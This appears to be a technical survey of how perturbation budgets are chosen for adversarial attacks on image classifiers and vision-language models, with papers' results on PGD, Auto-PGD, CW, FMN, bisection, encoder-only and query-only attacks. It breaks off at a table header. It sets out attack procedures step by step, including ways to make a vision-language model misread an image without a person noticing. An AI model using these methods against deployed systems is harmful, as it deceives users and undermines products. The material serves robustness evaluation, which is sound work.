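Researchers who train CLIP encoders to resist attack often use budgets of 1/255 to 4/255. One likely reason is that training for larger budgets lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Qin and colleagues found that their method was 72.7% accurate on unaltered ImageNet photographs when trained for 4/255 and 51.2% accurate when trained for 16/255. Another likely reason is that the same per-pixel budget allows a larger total change on a larger image. On a 224 × 224 image, 1/255 allows almost as large an L2 norm as 8/255 does on a CIFAR-10 image.

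### How the values reached vision-language models

*On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (2023), by Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues, was one of the first broad studies of ordinary accuracy under attack. They attacked only the vision encoders of three models and then tested the complete models. Their "normal" budget for projected gradient descent (PGD) was 8/255, which they justified with the words "as used in prior works". Their "strong" budget was 0.2, or 51/255. They described the normal changes as almost imperceptible and the strong ones as obvious.

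They also ran an attack known as CW, which has no fixed budget. It adds the size of the change to the quantity that the search tries to minimise, and its normal and strong settings differ in how heavily they weight success against size. One of their tests asked each model to describe an image and checked whether the closest human caption in the whole dataset belonged to that image:

| Model | No attack | PGD at 8/255 | PGD at 51/255 | CW, normal | CW, strong |
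|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 36.6% | 13.1% | 3.8% | 33.0% | 29.8% |
| BLIP2-T5 | 32.3% | 1.4% | 0.1% | 23.1% | 17.0% |
| InstructBLIP | 37.8% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 27.4% | 20.7% |

For two of the three models, 8/255 already removed nearly all correct matches, so a budget six times as large could add little. Smaller budgets would have shown more about where those models begin to fail. The strong PGD setting also uses more computation than the normal one, with 40 steps instead of 20. At 2/255 per step, 20 steps could change a pixel value by at most 40/255, so the attack needed more steps to use all of the larger budget.

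The same budget did far less damage on some other tasks. On ScienceQA, a set of science questions with images, the normal attacks reduced each complete model's accuracy by less than 7%, although the encoders' accuracy on the task used to build the attack fell below 1%. Cui and colleagues suggest that the question may concern something the attack did not target, and that the text of the question may supply enough context to answer it. The strength of a budget such as 8/255 therefore depends on the task.

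Later papers reused both settings. Malik and colleagues attacked LLaVA at 8/255, and a 2025 privacy study discussed below tested 0.2 because Cui and colleagues had. For small pictures, 0.2 is an extreme value. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note that noise of this size makes most CIFAR-10 images completely unrecognisable. They also ask researchers to think carefully about any norm bound and justify it, which citing prior work does not do.

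### One budget, the smallest budget or all of them

The best argument for a customary value is that it makes results comparable. If two attacks face the same limit, model, images and success criterion, the one with the higher success rate is better under those conditions. A stated budget also makes a defender's claim precise. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to resist L2 changes up to 1.5. A successful attack within that limit refutes the claim. An attack under a different norm may reveal a serious weakness without refuting the claim, which covers only L2 changes.

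A ranking of models at one budget may not hold at another. Suppose model A fails on every image, but only once the change reaches 4/255, while model B fails on half the images at 1/255 and on the other half at 7/255. At a budget of 2/255, A withstands every attack and B withstands half. At 5/255, A withstands none and B still withstands half.

The ranking of published defences can change with the perturbation budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) re-ranked published image classifiers at budgets other than the reference value of RobustBench, a public benchmark. On CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places under the L2 norm. On ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places under the L∞ norm. The researchers call the usual single value arbitrary.

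Instead of choosing ε, researchers can measure the minimal adversarial distance, the size of the smallest change that alters the output for a given image. Szegedy and colleagues aimed to find this smallest change in 2013. The NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge scored each defence by the size of the smallest changes that made it give a wrong label. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) describes the winning entry, whose mean L2 distance was 11.41% larger than the runner-up's.

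The average distance to a successful attack can hide how often a model fails after very small changes. Two models can have the same mean, 4/255, even if one of them fails on half of its images after a change of 1/255. The measured distance is also only an upper bound on the true one, since a better search might find a smaller change that works.

Minimal changes are also fragile, because they move the image only just past the point where the model fails. In their report on the 2017 contest, Kurakin and colleagues note that rounding each pixel to 8 bits can sometimes defeat the early minimum-size attack. When the output is free text, researchers still have to decide what counts as a changed output. A judge's threshold of 0.3 will usually give a shorter distance than 0.7, so part of the arbitrary choice moves from the budget to the success criterion.

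Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting a whole curve of success against ε. If d(x) is the minimal distance for image x, the matching curve for the model's robustness is

**ρ(ε) = the share of images with d(x) > ε**

The curve contains the results of both other methods. Its height at 8/255 is the result for a fixed budget of 8/255, and the area under it equals the mean minimal distance, if the curve counts every image and continues until it reaches zero. Unlike the mean, the curve also shows how the minimal distance varies between images. A's curve drops from 100% to zero at 4/255, while B's falls in two steps.

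A curve of attack success against budget can also expose a faulty attack. Success should never fall as the budget grows, since a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. At 128/255, or about 0.5, an attacker can turn any photograph into the same plain grey, so no model can do better than guess. Mądry and colleagues used this limit to criticise an earlier defence paper, which had reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, so its attack must have missed changes that the budget allowed.

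*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds a second curve, which plots accuracy against the number of search steps or queries to the model. The two curves measure different things, since an attack can fail at 8/255 because no harmful change that small exists or because the search stopped too early.

The main objection to curves is that they take more work. An attack designed for a fixed budget needs a new run for each value of ε, or a binary search for each image. Algorithms that look for the smallest change need only one run, because the researcher can sort the distances they find and draw the curve from those. With a closed vision-language model, each extra budget means another set of images and another round of replies to score, which is probably why many studies report only one or two values.

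A curve also does not show which budgets matter. Scionis and colleagues propose ranking each defence by the gap between its curve and the best result in the pool, summed over all budgets. This removes the need for a reference ε, but it counts budgets that a particular user may not care about. For example, A and B would tie on a plain sum of these gaps, but someone who expects changes of no more than 2/255 should still prefer A.

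### Searching without a fixed budget

An attacker can also leave the size open and make large changes costly. The CW attack that Cui and colleagues used looks for the change that minimises

**‖δ‖₂ + c·g(x + δ)**

Here g is positive while the model is still right and zero once it is wrong, and c sets how much success matters compared with the size of the change. The argument for this method is that some images need a larger change than others to fool the model. If one image needs a change of a single level and another needs ten, a fixed budget of ten lets the search add far more noise to the first image than necessary.

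c is harder to interpret than ε. A reader can picture a change of 8 levels but can't tell from c = 20 what the altered image looks like. Cui and colleagues raised c from 20 to 100 for their strong CW setting, along with the number and size of the steps. They found the changes still imperceptible, while strong PGD left obvious noise. Although both settings are called "strong", the CW attack was also much less effective, with LLaVA-1.5 still at 29.8% in the caption test against 3.8% under PGD. Penalizing the L2 norm also doesn't directly penalize visibility, because the norm ignores how well texture hides noise.

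*VIP* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence on attacks that don't fix the perturbation size in advance. Its attack protects privacy by hiding one object in a photograph from a vision-language model while leaving the rest of the scene readable. It reduces the vision encoder's attention to the object's region and the strength of the signals from that region. In the main experiments, the search had no fixed budget and no penalty on visible change. Instead, it relied on small steps and on stopping once the model no longer reported the object.

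They then repeated the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with two fixed budgets. The table shows the share of images in which the model still detected the object, and two scores of similarity to the original. SSIM compares local statistics such as contrast, while LPIPS compares features from a neural network. A higher SSIM or a lower LPIPS means the altered image is closer to the original.

| Model | Budget | Object still detected | SSIM | LPIPS |
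|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2-T5 | 20/255 | 30.8% | 0.938 | 0.039 |
| BLIP2-T5 | 0.2 (51/255) | 12.2% | 0.804 | 0.175 |
| BLIP2-T5 | None | 6.1% | 0.893 | 0.097 |
| InstructBLIP | 20/255 | 39.6% | 0.937 | 0.039 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.2 (51/255) | 7.9% | 0.638 | 0.387 |
| InstructBLIP | None | 10.5% | 0.864 | 0.127 |

Images made with a budget of 0.2 were worse on both similarity scores than images made with no budget. On BLIP2-T5, the limited attack also hid the object less often. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues' explanation is that a suitable limit depends on a region's texture, and one high limit for the whole image can lead the search to poor solutions with visible noise in flat areas.

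That explanation is plausible but incomplete. A search with no limit can make every change that a search limited to 0.2 can make, so the limit itself cannot make an image worse. The difference has to come from how the searches ran. The unlimited search may have made a few large changes, hidden the object quickly and stopped, while the limited search ran longer and spread its changes more widely. Data on the number of steps and the largest change in each image would help test this.

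The 20/255 limit gave the best image quality but left more objects detectable, so the study does not show that researchers should drop budgets in general. The researchers also ran an older attack with and without its usual limit. On LLaVA-1.5, removing the limit reduced detection only from 17.1% to 13.5%, while SSIM fell from 0.986 to 0.670. Both attacks stopped once the model no longer reported the object, so early stopping alone does not keep the changes small without a limit on their size.

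### Budgets based on who sees the image

All of these methods measure the distance from an original image. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) objects that real attackers seldom have to stay close to one. Its example is a person who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to avoid automatic detection. The viewers are on the attacker's side and will accept cropping, an added border or a recording of a television screen, although these changes are very large in any pixel norm.

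Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five situations by what the attacker must preserve:

- **Indistinguishable change:** the attacker receives an image and must alter it so that nobody can tell it from the original.
- **Content-preserving change:** the alteration may be obvious, but the image must keep its content, such as a particular person.
- **Non-suspicious input:** the attacker may supply any image that looks real.
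- **Content-constrained input:** the attacker may supply any image with a required kind of content, such as any cat.
- **Unconstrained input:** anything goes.

A small norm budget describes only the first situation well. Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers who claim a security benefit to name a realistic attacker who faces the limit they study. They accept that there are other reasons to study small changes.

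Carlini and colleagues concede much of this, calling the norm-limited attacker "highly limited" and agreeing that it does not match real threats perfectly. They defend norms because norms make results checkable. Anyone can measure whether a change exceeds 8/255, and a single working attack within the limit disproves a claim of robustness. A limit of "no change that a person would notice" can't be tested this way until someone specifies the person and the viewing conditions.

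They add that a model that fails under small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks, but that withstanding small changes does not guarantee it will withstand others. The first claim holds for an attacker who can edit the image file, since that attacker can make the small changes too. It is less certain for an attacker who can only place objects in front of a camera and cannot control individual pixels.

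Vision-language models have since given researchers a more realistic reason to keep changes subtle. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) considers a person who looks at a picture and asks a trusted model about it. If the picture looks normal, the person has no warning that the model has perceived something else, whereas a crude alteration would reveal the attack.

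By their definition, an attack succeeds if the model's reply serves the attacker's purpose and the attack meets an "observer constraint", which requires that an outside observer be unable to distinguish the conversation, including the image, from a reference the attacker chose. The reference could be an ordinary exchange about an ordinary picture if the observer is a person reading the reply, or a routine submission if the observer is an auditor who later inspects a product photograph. The altered image should stay close to its source under whatever measure the observer uses.

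A requirement that changes go unnoticed can be much looser when the observer has never seen the original image. That person cannot notice that a wall has become slightly grainier, and may blame visible noise on poor compression. An auditor with both files can subtract one from the other and find a change of a single intensity level in one pixel.

In the same paper's experiments, Zhang and colleagues used the L∞ norm with the customary budget of 8/255 by default, and raised it to 32/255 for some images with prominent text because those were harder to attack. They based neither value on what an observer would accept. To do that, a researcher would have to show altered images to suitable viewers, with or without the originals, and find the budget at which they begin to object. This threshold would vary with the picture, the screen and the viewer's task, which would make results harder to compare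 across papers. Reporting the full curve of attack success against budget, with the viewers' threshold marked on it, would keep results comparable and still justify the choice of budget.

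## How a search inside the budget works and what it costs

A perturbation budget limits the changes an attacker may make, but the attacker still has to find a harmful one. At 8/255, the number of permitted versions of a 224 × 224 photograph can have more than 185,000 digits, so nobody can try them all. An attacker with white-box access follows the gradient, and an attacker without that access tests guesses. Researchers measure the computation in steps, each usually one forward and one backward pass through the model, or in queries, each of which runs the model on one image.

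### Projected gradient descent

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). In the form that Mądry and colleagues use, it repeats a single update:

**xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇L(xₜ)))**

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, α is the step size, and Π returns the image to the budget. One step goes like this:

1. The model processes the current image, and the attacker computes the loss.
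2. A backward pass gives the gradient, with one entry for each pixel value.
3. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry and moves each value up or down by α. A targeted attack moves the opposite way, to lower the loss on the desired reply.
4. Any value that is now more than ε from its original goes back to the nearer limit.
5. Any value outside 0 to 255 goes back to 0 or 255.

With a budget of 8/255 and a step of 2/255, a pixel value of 120 rises to 122, 124, 126 and then 128 if the gradient keeps pointing upwards. A fifth step would take it to 130, which exceeds the budget, so the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient's sign then changes, the value drops to 126. A value that starts at 252 can rise only to 255, the maximum for a pixel.

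An L∞ budget limits each value separately, so the attacker can move every value by α, even one with a tiny gradient, without reducing how far the others can move. Under an L2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself and, if the perturbation δ is then longer than ε, multiplies δ by ε/‖δ‖₂. Clipping to the valid range afterwards cannot break either budget, because it only moves values back towards the original.

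The step size and the number of steps determine how much of the budget the search can use:

| Budget | Step size α | Steps from the original to the limit | Steps from one limit to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 1/255 | 4 | 8 |
| 8/255 | 2/255 | 4 | 8 |
| 8/255 | 0.1/255 | 80 | 160 |
| 8/255 | 16/255 | 1 | 1 |

If a search starts at the original image, α times the number of steps must be at least ε for the search to reach the edge of the budget. Twenty steps of 0.1/255 cannot move any value by more than 2/255, so an attack reported at 8/255 with these settings would actually be an attack at 2/255. Very large steps prevent the search from making small corrections. With α = 16/255 and a budget of 8/255, every step moves each value to its upper or lower limit.

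An attack can keep lowering accuracy after it has taken enough steps to reach the limit. Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 classifier with a budget of 8/255. One step of 8/255 left 56.1% accuracy, seven PGD steps of 2/255 left 50.0%, and 20 left 45.8%. Seven steps are enough to move any pixel value from the original to its limit, so the further drop between seven and 20 steps probably came from values that changed direction as the gradient changed.

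### Restarts

PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget. An attacker can run it several times from different points and keep the most damaging result, at the price of one full search per run. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this helps on a classifier of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.3 (77/255):

| Steps per run | Runs | Total steps | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
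| 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Using fifty times as much computation lowered accuracy by 3.9 points. PGD runs from 100,000 random starting points around single images ended about as far apart as two random points in the budget, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers. This led to the conjecture that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

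The conjecture depends on gradients leading the search to harmful changes. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) used an L2 budget of 2.0 to attack digit classifiers that Mądry and colleagues had trained against L∞ changes. Accuracy was 79.6% after a single PGD run, 59.8% after 100 runs, and 16.7% after a search that used no gradients. Researchers call it gradient masking when harmful changes exist but the gradient doesn't lead to them.

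### Auto-PGD

Many published defences looked stronger than they were because the researchers had tested them with a poorly tuned search. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blame the fixed step size and the usual loss in particular. With their Auto-PGD, the user chooses only the number of steps.

It starts with a step of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole budget, and decides at set checkpoints whether to halve it. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Auto-PGD halves the step if either of these holds:

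- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the step size did not change there either.

After halving the step size, the search resumes from the best image so far. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous move, which smooths the path while the steps are large. With a budget of 8/255, the step size could shrink from 16/255 to 0.125/255 by step 94. A longer run explores for more steps, so its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher.

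Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 defended classifiers. The PGD version that most often did best used a step of ε/4, which is the familiar 2/255 at a budget of 8/255. Auto-PGD lowered average accuracy by a further 0.8 to 1.9 points, depending on the loss. Replacing the usual cross-entropy loss had a larger effect, lowering average accuracy under Auto-PGD from 54.0% to 48.5%.

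The trouble with cross-entropy is that its gradient shrinks towards zero when the model is nearly certain of the right answer, and the computer may then round it to exactly zero. Croce and Hein found this on one CIFAR-10 defence, where almost every gradient entry was zero and PGD achieved little. Dividing the classifier's scores by a constant changes none of its decisions, but it was enough to make the attack work. Their replacement loss has this correction built in:

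**loss = −(score of the right class − best other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)**

Multiplying every score by the same number leaves this ratio unchanged.

The step-size rule carries over directly to vision-language models, since it depends only on whether the loss is rising. The replacement loss is harder to transfer, because a caption is a sequence of choices, not a single label. But the rounding problem could also arise in these models, and it may partly explain why Malik and colleagues did more damage to LLaVA at 8/255 after switching to higher numerical precision.

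### Searching for the smallest change

PGD searches for a successful perturbation within a fixed ε. Finding the smallest ε that works for an image requires adjusting the perturbation's size as well as its direction.

DeepFool treats the classifier as linear around the current image. In a linear model with margin s and gradient g, the nearest image that gets a wrong answer is at an L2 distance of s/‖g‖₂. DeepFool computes this distance for every competing class, moves towards the nearest one and repeats, because the real classifier is not linear. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) report in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* that DeepFool is fast but finds larger perturbations than other methods do. It also needs a gradient for every class, which is practical with ten labels but not with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

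In the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which Cui and colleagues used, most of the computation goes into finding c, the weight given to fooling the model relative to keeping the change small. If c is too small, the search stays too close to the original image to fool the model, and if it is too large, the change is bigger than necessary. The attacker therefore has to search for c separately on each image. Pintor and colleagues allowed nine values of c with up to 250 steps each, or up to 2,250 steps per image.

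Their own method, Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN), changes ε while PGD is running. Each iteration does two things:

- **Adjust ε.** Until the search first fools the model, it estimates the remaining distance as the margin divided by the gradient's dual norm and sets ε to reach that far. Afterwards it shrinks ε by a small percentage whenever the current image fools the model and enlarges ε by the same percentage whenever it does not.
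- **Adjust δ.** It takes one gradient step and projects the result onto the new ε and the valid pixel range.

The search moves the image back and forth across the boundary between right and wrong answers in shrinking steps, and keeps the smallest perturbation that caused a wrong answer. *HO-FMN* (2024), a later version with tuned settings, starts with no limit on ε so that the first steps can try perturbations of any size.

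On all seven classifiers in the study, FMN under the L∞ norm needed 5 to 34 queries to come within 10% of the distance it reached after 1,000 queries. Other norms could take longer, up to 631 queries in one L1 test.

The distances FMN finds are still upper bounds. For the CIFAR-10 classifier of Mądry and colleagues, it found a median of 0.032, or about 8.2/255. But the best fixed-budget attacks reduce that classifier's accuracy to 44.0% at 8/255, which means it misclassifies more than half of the images at a slightly smaller distance. Either FMN slightly overestimated the distance or its 1,000 test images were a little easier to classify than average.

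Far smaller changes can fool undefended classifiers. With an L∞ budget of 0.0004 on ImageNet photographs, FMN reached a 55.2% success rate against a ResNet-18 classifier, and PGD reached 51.0%. That budget is a tenth of one grey level, a change too small for an ordinary image file to store.

FMN needs a differentiable loss that turns negative exactly when the attack succeeds, such as a classifier's margin. When a separate judge model rates a vision-language model's free-text reply and returns only a number, the researcher cannot compute a gradient through the judge and has to choose a stand-in, such as the probability of the first wrong token. The smallest change that succeeds on the stand-in may differ from the smallest change that the judge rates as a success.

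### Bisection

The alternative is to run unmodified PGD at several budgets. For example, trying all 16 budgets from 1/255 to 16/255 to find the smallest that works on an image takes 1,600 steps, at 100 steps per run.

Bisection takes four runs, or 400 steps, if the researcher already knows that the attack succeeds at 16/255. The first run uses 8/255. If it fails, the second uses 12/255. If that succeeds, the third uses 10/255, and a fourth run, at 9/255 if the third succeeds or 11/255 if it fails, identifies the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds. If the attack might fail even at 16/255, a fifth run may be necessary, for a total of 500 steps.

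Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, use a version that needs no upper limit in advance. It starts at ε = 1/255 and doubles ε after each failure or halves it after each success until it has one budget that works and one that doesn't. It then bisects between them. They allow ten runs per image.

Bisection assumes that success never falls as ε grows, which is certain only for the best possible attack. A real search may do worse at a larger ε because it starts from a different random point, takes larger steps or ends at a worse point. If PGD fails by chance at 8/255 on an image where it would have worked at 5/255, bisection searches only above 8/255 and misses the smaller budget that works.

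In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) report two such reversals, in which a larger budget seemed to do less damage. They measured damage by how far the model's F1 score fell on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects a picture contains. F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases the model catches. Under one attack on LLaVA-1.5-13B, the score was 65.5% at 2/255 and 66.4% at 4/255. Under another on LLaVA-1.5-7B, it was 62.1% at 2/255 and 64.3% at 4/255.

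These differences are small, and with 500 test images they could be chance. The F1 score may also be misleading, because a model that ignored the picture and always answered "yes" would score 66.7% on a balanced set of questions. A rise from 65.5% to 66.4% could therefore mean that the model was using the picture less. Both searches also optimised a measure of the vision encoder's output rather than the answers, so a search could improve on that measure while being less effective at causing wrong answers.

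An average can also hide reversals. If ten images become harder to attack at the larger budget and twenty become easier, the overall success rate still rises, but bisection gives a wrong result for some of the ten. Repeating each failed run from a new random starting point reduces this risk but uses up some of the computation that bisection saves.

### Comparing searches at equal cost

Papers that introduce new attacks usually present evidence that they beat older ones, but the new attack often has more computation or a better-tuned setup. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine image classifiers and stopped every search after a combined 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. This limit allows 1,000 steps for a method that makes one pass of each kind per step. For a fixed-budget attack, those steps were split among ten trial perturbation budgets, which left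 100 steps for each.

They scored each attack by its whole curve of accuracy against budget. Let A be the area under an attack's curve, A_best the area when every image gets the smallest perturbation that any attack found, and A_none the area if accuracy never fell. The score is

**(A_none − A) / (A_none − A_best)**

It is 100% for an attack that matches the best known result on every image and 0% for one that never succeeds. The L∞ results include:

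| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, trying several target classes | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| Auto-PGD | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Basic iterative method (an early form of PGD) | 94.6% | 98.0% |
| One-step attack | 62.9% | not listed |
| DeepFool | 46.8% | not listed |

Auto-PGD does not search for the smallest perturbation by itself, but when run inside a bisection over the budget, it matched or beat the attacks that do. FMN scored about 98% on ImageNet. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size.

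Scores differ less between good methods than between implementations of the same method. On ImageNet, the original Auto-PGD code scored 39.1%, while another library's version, which used a different loss by default, scored 97.0%. Under the L1 norm on CIFAR-10, a third library's version scored about 26%, against 91% for the original. It made five random starts at each budget instead of one, and ran out of passes before trying smaller budgets. Restarts can weaken an attack when the total computation is fixed.

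Attacks that make similar numbers of forward passes can take different amounts of time. On ImageNet, the basic iterative method took 1,294 seconds and FMN took 335, although both made about 1,000 forward passes.

These rankings come from 2024 and cover only image classifiers. The lesson about step sizes probably applies to vision-language models too, but the exact ranking may not, because those models have different losses and far more possible outputs.

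### Searching through the vision encoder alone

The language model uses most of the compute in each step of an attack on a vision-language model. A search that targets the final text has to run the language model forwards and backwards at every step. An attacker can leave the language model out and search instead for a perturbation that moves the vision encoder's output away from its original value.

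VEAttack, the method of Mei and colleagues, lowers the cosine similarity between the encoder's vectors for the original and altered images. It needs neither a question nor a correct answer. The similarity is at its maximum of 1 at the original image, so the gradient there is zero and the search has to start from a slightly altered image.

An attack's effect depends on which of CLIP's vectors it targets. CLIP produces one summary vector for the whole image and one vector for each patch, and LLaVA passes only the patch vectors to its language model. At a budget of 4/255, attacking the summary vector lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CIDEr captioning score from 115.5 to 25.5, while attacking the patch vectors lowered it to 7.1. Attacking both lowered it to 10.5, which was less effective than attacking the patch vectors alone.

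Mei and colleagues also prove that if the projector is a single matrix, the change in its output is at least σ times the change in the patch vectors, where σ is the matrix's smallest singular value. They measured a σ of about 0.6, so in that case the change cannot vanish before it reaches the language model. The projector in LLaVA-1.5 has two layers with a nonlinear step between them, so the proof doesn't strictly cover it. The proof also doesn't show that the language model will use the changed part. The experiments are better evidence on both points.

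The table gives their times for whole datasets on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The "ensemble" combines several searches through the full model.

| Search | Hours, COCO captions | CIDEr left | Hours, TextVQA | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 115.5 | 0.4 | 37.1% |
| Auto-PGD, full model | 25.5 | 13.1 | 22.7 | 8.1% |
| Ensemble, full model | 41.9 | 3.1 | 37.8 | 0.0% |
| VEAttack, 4/255, 100 steps | 8.5 | 7.1 | 6.7 | 10.1% |
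| VEAttack, 8/255, 50 steps | 5.3 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 9.4% |

Mei and colleagues describe this as an eightfold saving, from 41.9 hours to 5.3, but part of it comes from halving the number of steps. With 100 steps, VEAttack is about five times as fast as the ensemble and three times as fast as Auto-PGD. They estimated the full-model times from smaller samples. The ensemble remains the strongest attack in the table, so the encoder search is faster but does less damage.

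VEAttack can be compared more directly with a version that also disturbs the language model's internal vectors. This addition raised the time on the Flickr30k captioning set from 50 minutes to just over three hours, an increase of 278%. At 4/255, it lowered the Flickr30k captioning score a little further, from 6.3 to 5.4, but the COCO score was slightly higher than with the original attack.

The encoder search saves more when one altered image has to work on several tasks, because a full-model search targets one task at a time. VEAttack used the same altered image for captioning and question answering, and left a captioning score of 7.1 and 38.4% accuracy on VQAv2. Auto-PGD left a captioning score of 58.5 when it targeted VQAv2, and 45.9% accuracy on VQAv2 when it targeted captioning. It did better than VEAttack on VQAv2 when it targeted that task, leaving 25.3% accuracy, but this required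 a separate search.

### Fewer steps and the plateau near 8/255

VEAttack also needs few steps. Mei and colleagues used 100 by default, but 10 steps still cut performance by 84.4%, and 50 worked about as well as 100. These results fit their PGD step size of 1/255. With a budget of 4/255, a pixel value can reach its limit in four steps, which leaves six of the ten for corrections.

As the budget grew, the damage levelled off at around 8/255, which Mei and colleagues tentatively attribute to a gap between the encoder's output and the features that reach the language model. The caption results have a simpler explanation, because the score was already at 7.1 out of 115.5 at 4/255 and had little further to fall. TextVQA supports their view better. VEAttack left about 10% accuracy at 4/255 and 9.4% at 8/255, while the full-model ensemble left none, so the score could still fall but the encoder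 search barely lowered it. The plateau therefore comes from what this search optimises, and changes beyond 8/255 might still do more harm.

### Where the search spends its budget

An encoder search works best if the attacked model contains the encoder that the attacker used. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, February 2026) examined the case where it doesn't by comparing which image patches matter most to different models, taking the top fifth for each. For a CLIP encoder and LLaVA-1.5, the overlap (patches in both sets divided by patches in either) averaged 0.112. Two fifths picked at random would overlap by about 0.111, so CLIP's attention is no better than chance at identifying the patches LLaVA uses.

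A map of the patches that CLIP links to a written description of the image did better, with an overlap of 0.223. Their attack therefore has a captioning model describe the picture, computes this map M, and gives the important regions a larger share of the budget:

**ε at a pixel = r·ε + (1 − r)·ε·M / (average of M)**

Here r, between 0 and 1, is the share of the budget that goes equally to every pixel. The preparation adds one caption and one gradient computed through CLIP, and the search still does not use the language model.

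This is a region-weighted budget with an average limit of ε. If ε is 8/255, r is 0.5, and M is 1 on a quarter of the image and 0 elsewhere, the background gets a limit of 4/255 and the important quarter gets 20/255. The largest possible L2 norm is about a third higher than under a uniform limit of 8/255. A comparison with an ordinary attack "at 8/255" would favour the weighted attack unless the researcher also capped the largest change.

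Zhang and colleagues consider the mismatch between models a main reason why encoder attacks fail to transfer. The mismatch can't be decisive when the encoder is the same, though, since VEAttack does great damage to LLaVA without a map of which patches matter. A search that disturbs nearly every patch may work without one.

### Searching with queries alone

Without the weights, an attacker can still estimate a gradient if the model returns numerical scores. The attacker picks a direction u, moves the image a small distance h along it and the same distance back, and compares the two losses:

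**slope along u ≈ (L(x + h·u) − L(x − h·u)) / 2h**

If u changes a single pixel value, this gives one entry of the gradient. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the full gradient takes 301,056 queries, two for each value, instead of one backward pass. Twenty PGD steps would take about six million queries. Comparing each changed image with the original, instead of changing each value in both directions, would halve the number of queries but make the estimate less accurate.

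Using random directions that change every value at once takes fewer queries, but each direction gives only a little information about the gradient. With k random directions and n pixel values, the estimate's cosine similarity to the true gradient is typically about √(k/n) while k is much smaller than n. After 10,000 queries, enough for 5,000 directions, the similarity is about 0.18.

Attackers can also reduce n. If all the pixels in each 14 × 14 block change together, separately for each colour, a 224 × 224 image has only 768 values to estimate, and a full set of differences takes 1,536 queries, but the search can no longer find fine patterns.

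Square Attack doesn't estimate a gradient at all. It starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, in which each colour channel goes up or down by the full ε at random. Then it repeats a simple trial:

1. Pick a square at a random position.
2. For each colour channel, set the change inside the square to +ε or −ε at random.
3. Query the model once, and keep the square only if the loss has moved the right way.

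On a 224 × 224 image, the first squares are 50 pixels wide, and over a run of 10,000 queries they shrink in eight stages to 3 pixels. Every candidate changes almost every pixel by the full amount the budget allows, so the search never uses queries to approach the limit in small steps.

Andriushchenko and colleagues measured how many queries the search needed on three ordinary ImageNet classifiers, with an L∞ budget of 0.05 (12.75/255) and at most 10,000 queries per image. In the table, Bandits is an attack that estimates gradients, and SignHunter is one that searches for the sign of each change.

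| Average queries per successful attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 957 | 727 | 394 |
| SignHunter | 471 | 129 | 95 |
| Square Attack | 197 | 73 | 31 |

Square Attack failed on 0.3% of images for Inception v3 and on almost none for the other two models. On VGG-16 its median query count was one, so the random stripes alone fooled the model on at least half of the images.

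Most of the efficiency comes from the shape of the changes. On ResNet-50, the attack took 73 queries on average with squares of uniform sign, and 401 when it changed the same number of pixels at scattered positions with independent signs. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute this to the small square filters in convolutional networks, which respond most when a change covers a whole filter. Most vision-language models use transformer encoders that cut the image into patches, so the advantage may be larger or smaller there. Many closed models return only text, so the attacker has to turn replies into a score. That score often stays the same after a small change, and the search then can't tell whether the change helped.

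### Whether a larger budget makes the search cheaper

In the linear picture it does. Suppose all gradient entries have the same size and the smallest budget that works is ε_min. At exactly that budget, every pixel value has to move in the right direction. At a larger budget, wrong moves cancel some of the right ones, and the attack still succeeds if the share of right moves is at least

**½·(1 + ε_min/ε)**

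With an ε_min of 5.1/255, as in the earlier example of an even gradient, the search must get about 82% of the directions right at a budget of 8/255, 70% at 12.75/255 and 66% at 16/255. A larger budget therefore lets a cruder search succeed. This should help attackers without gradients most, because they must use queries to find each direction.

The clearest measurements across several budgets come from the digit classifiers that Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked under the L2 norm. Square Attack had the same limit of 10,000 queries throughout:

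| L2 budget | Accuracy left, PGD, 1 run | PGD, 100 runs | Square Attack |
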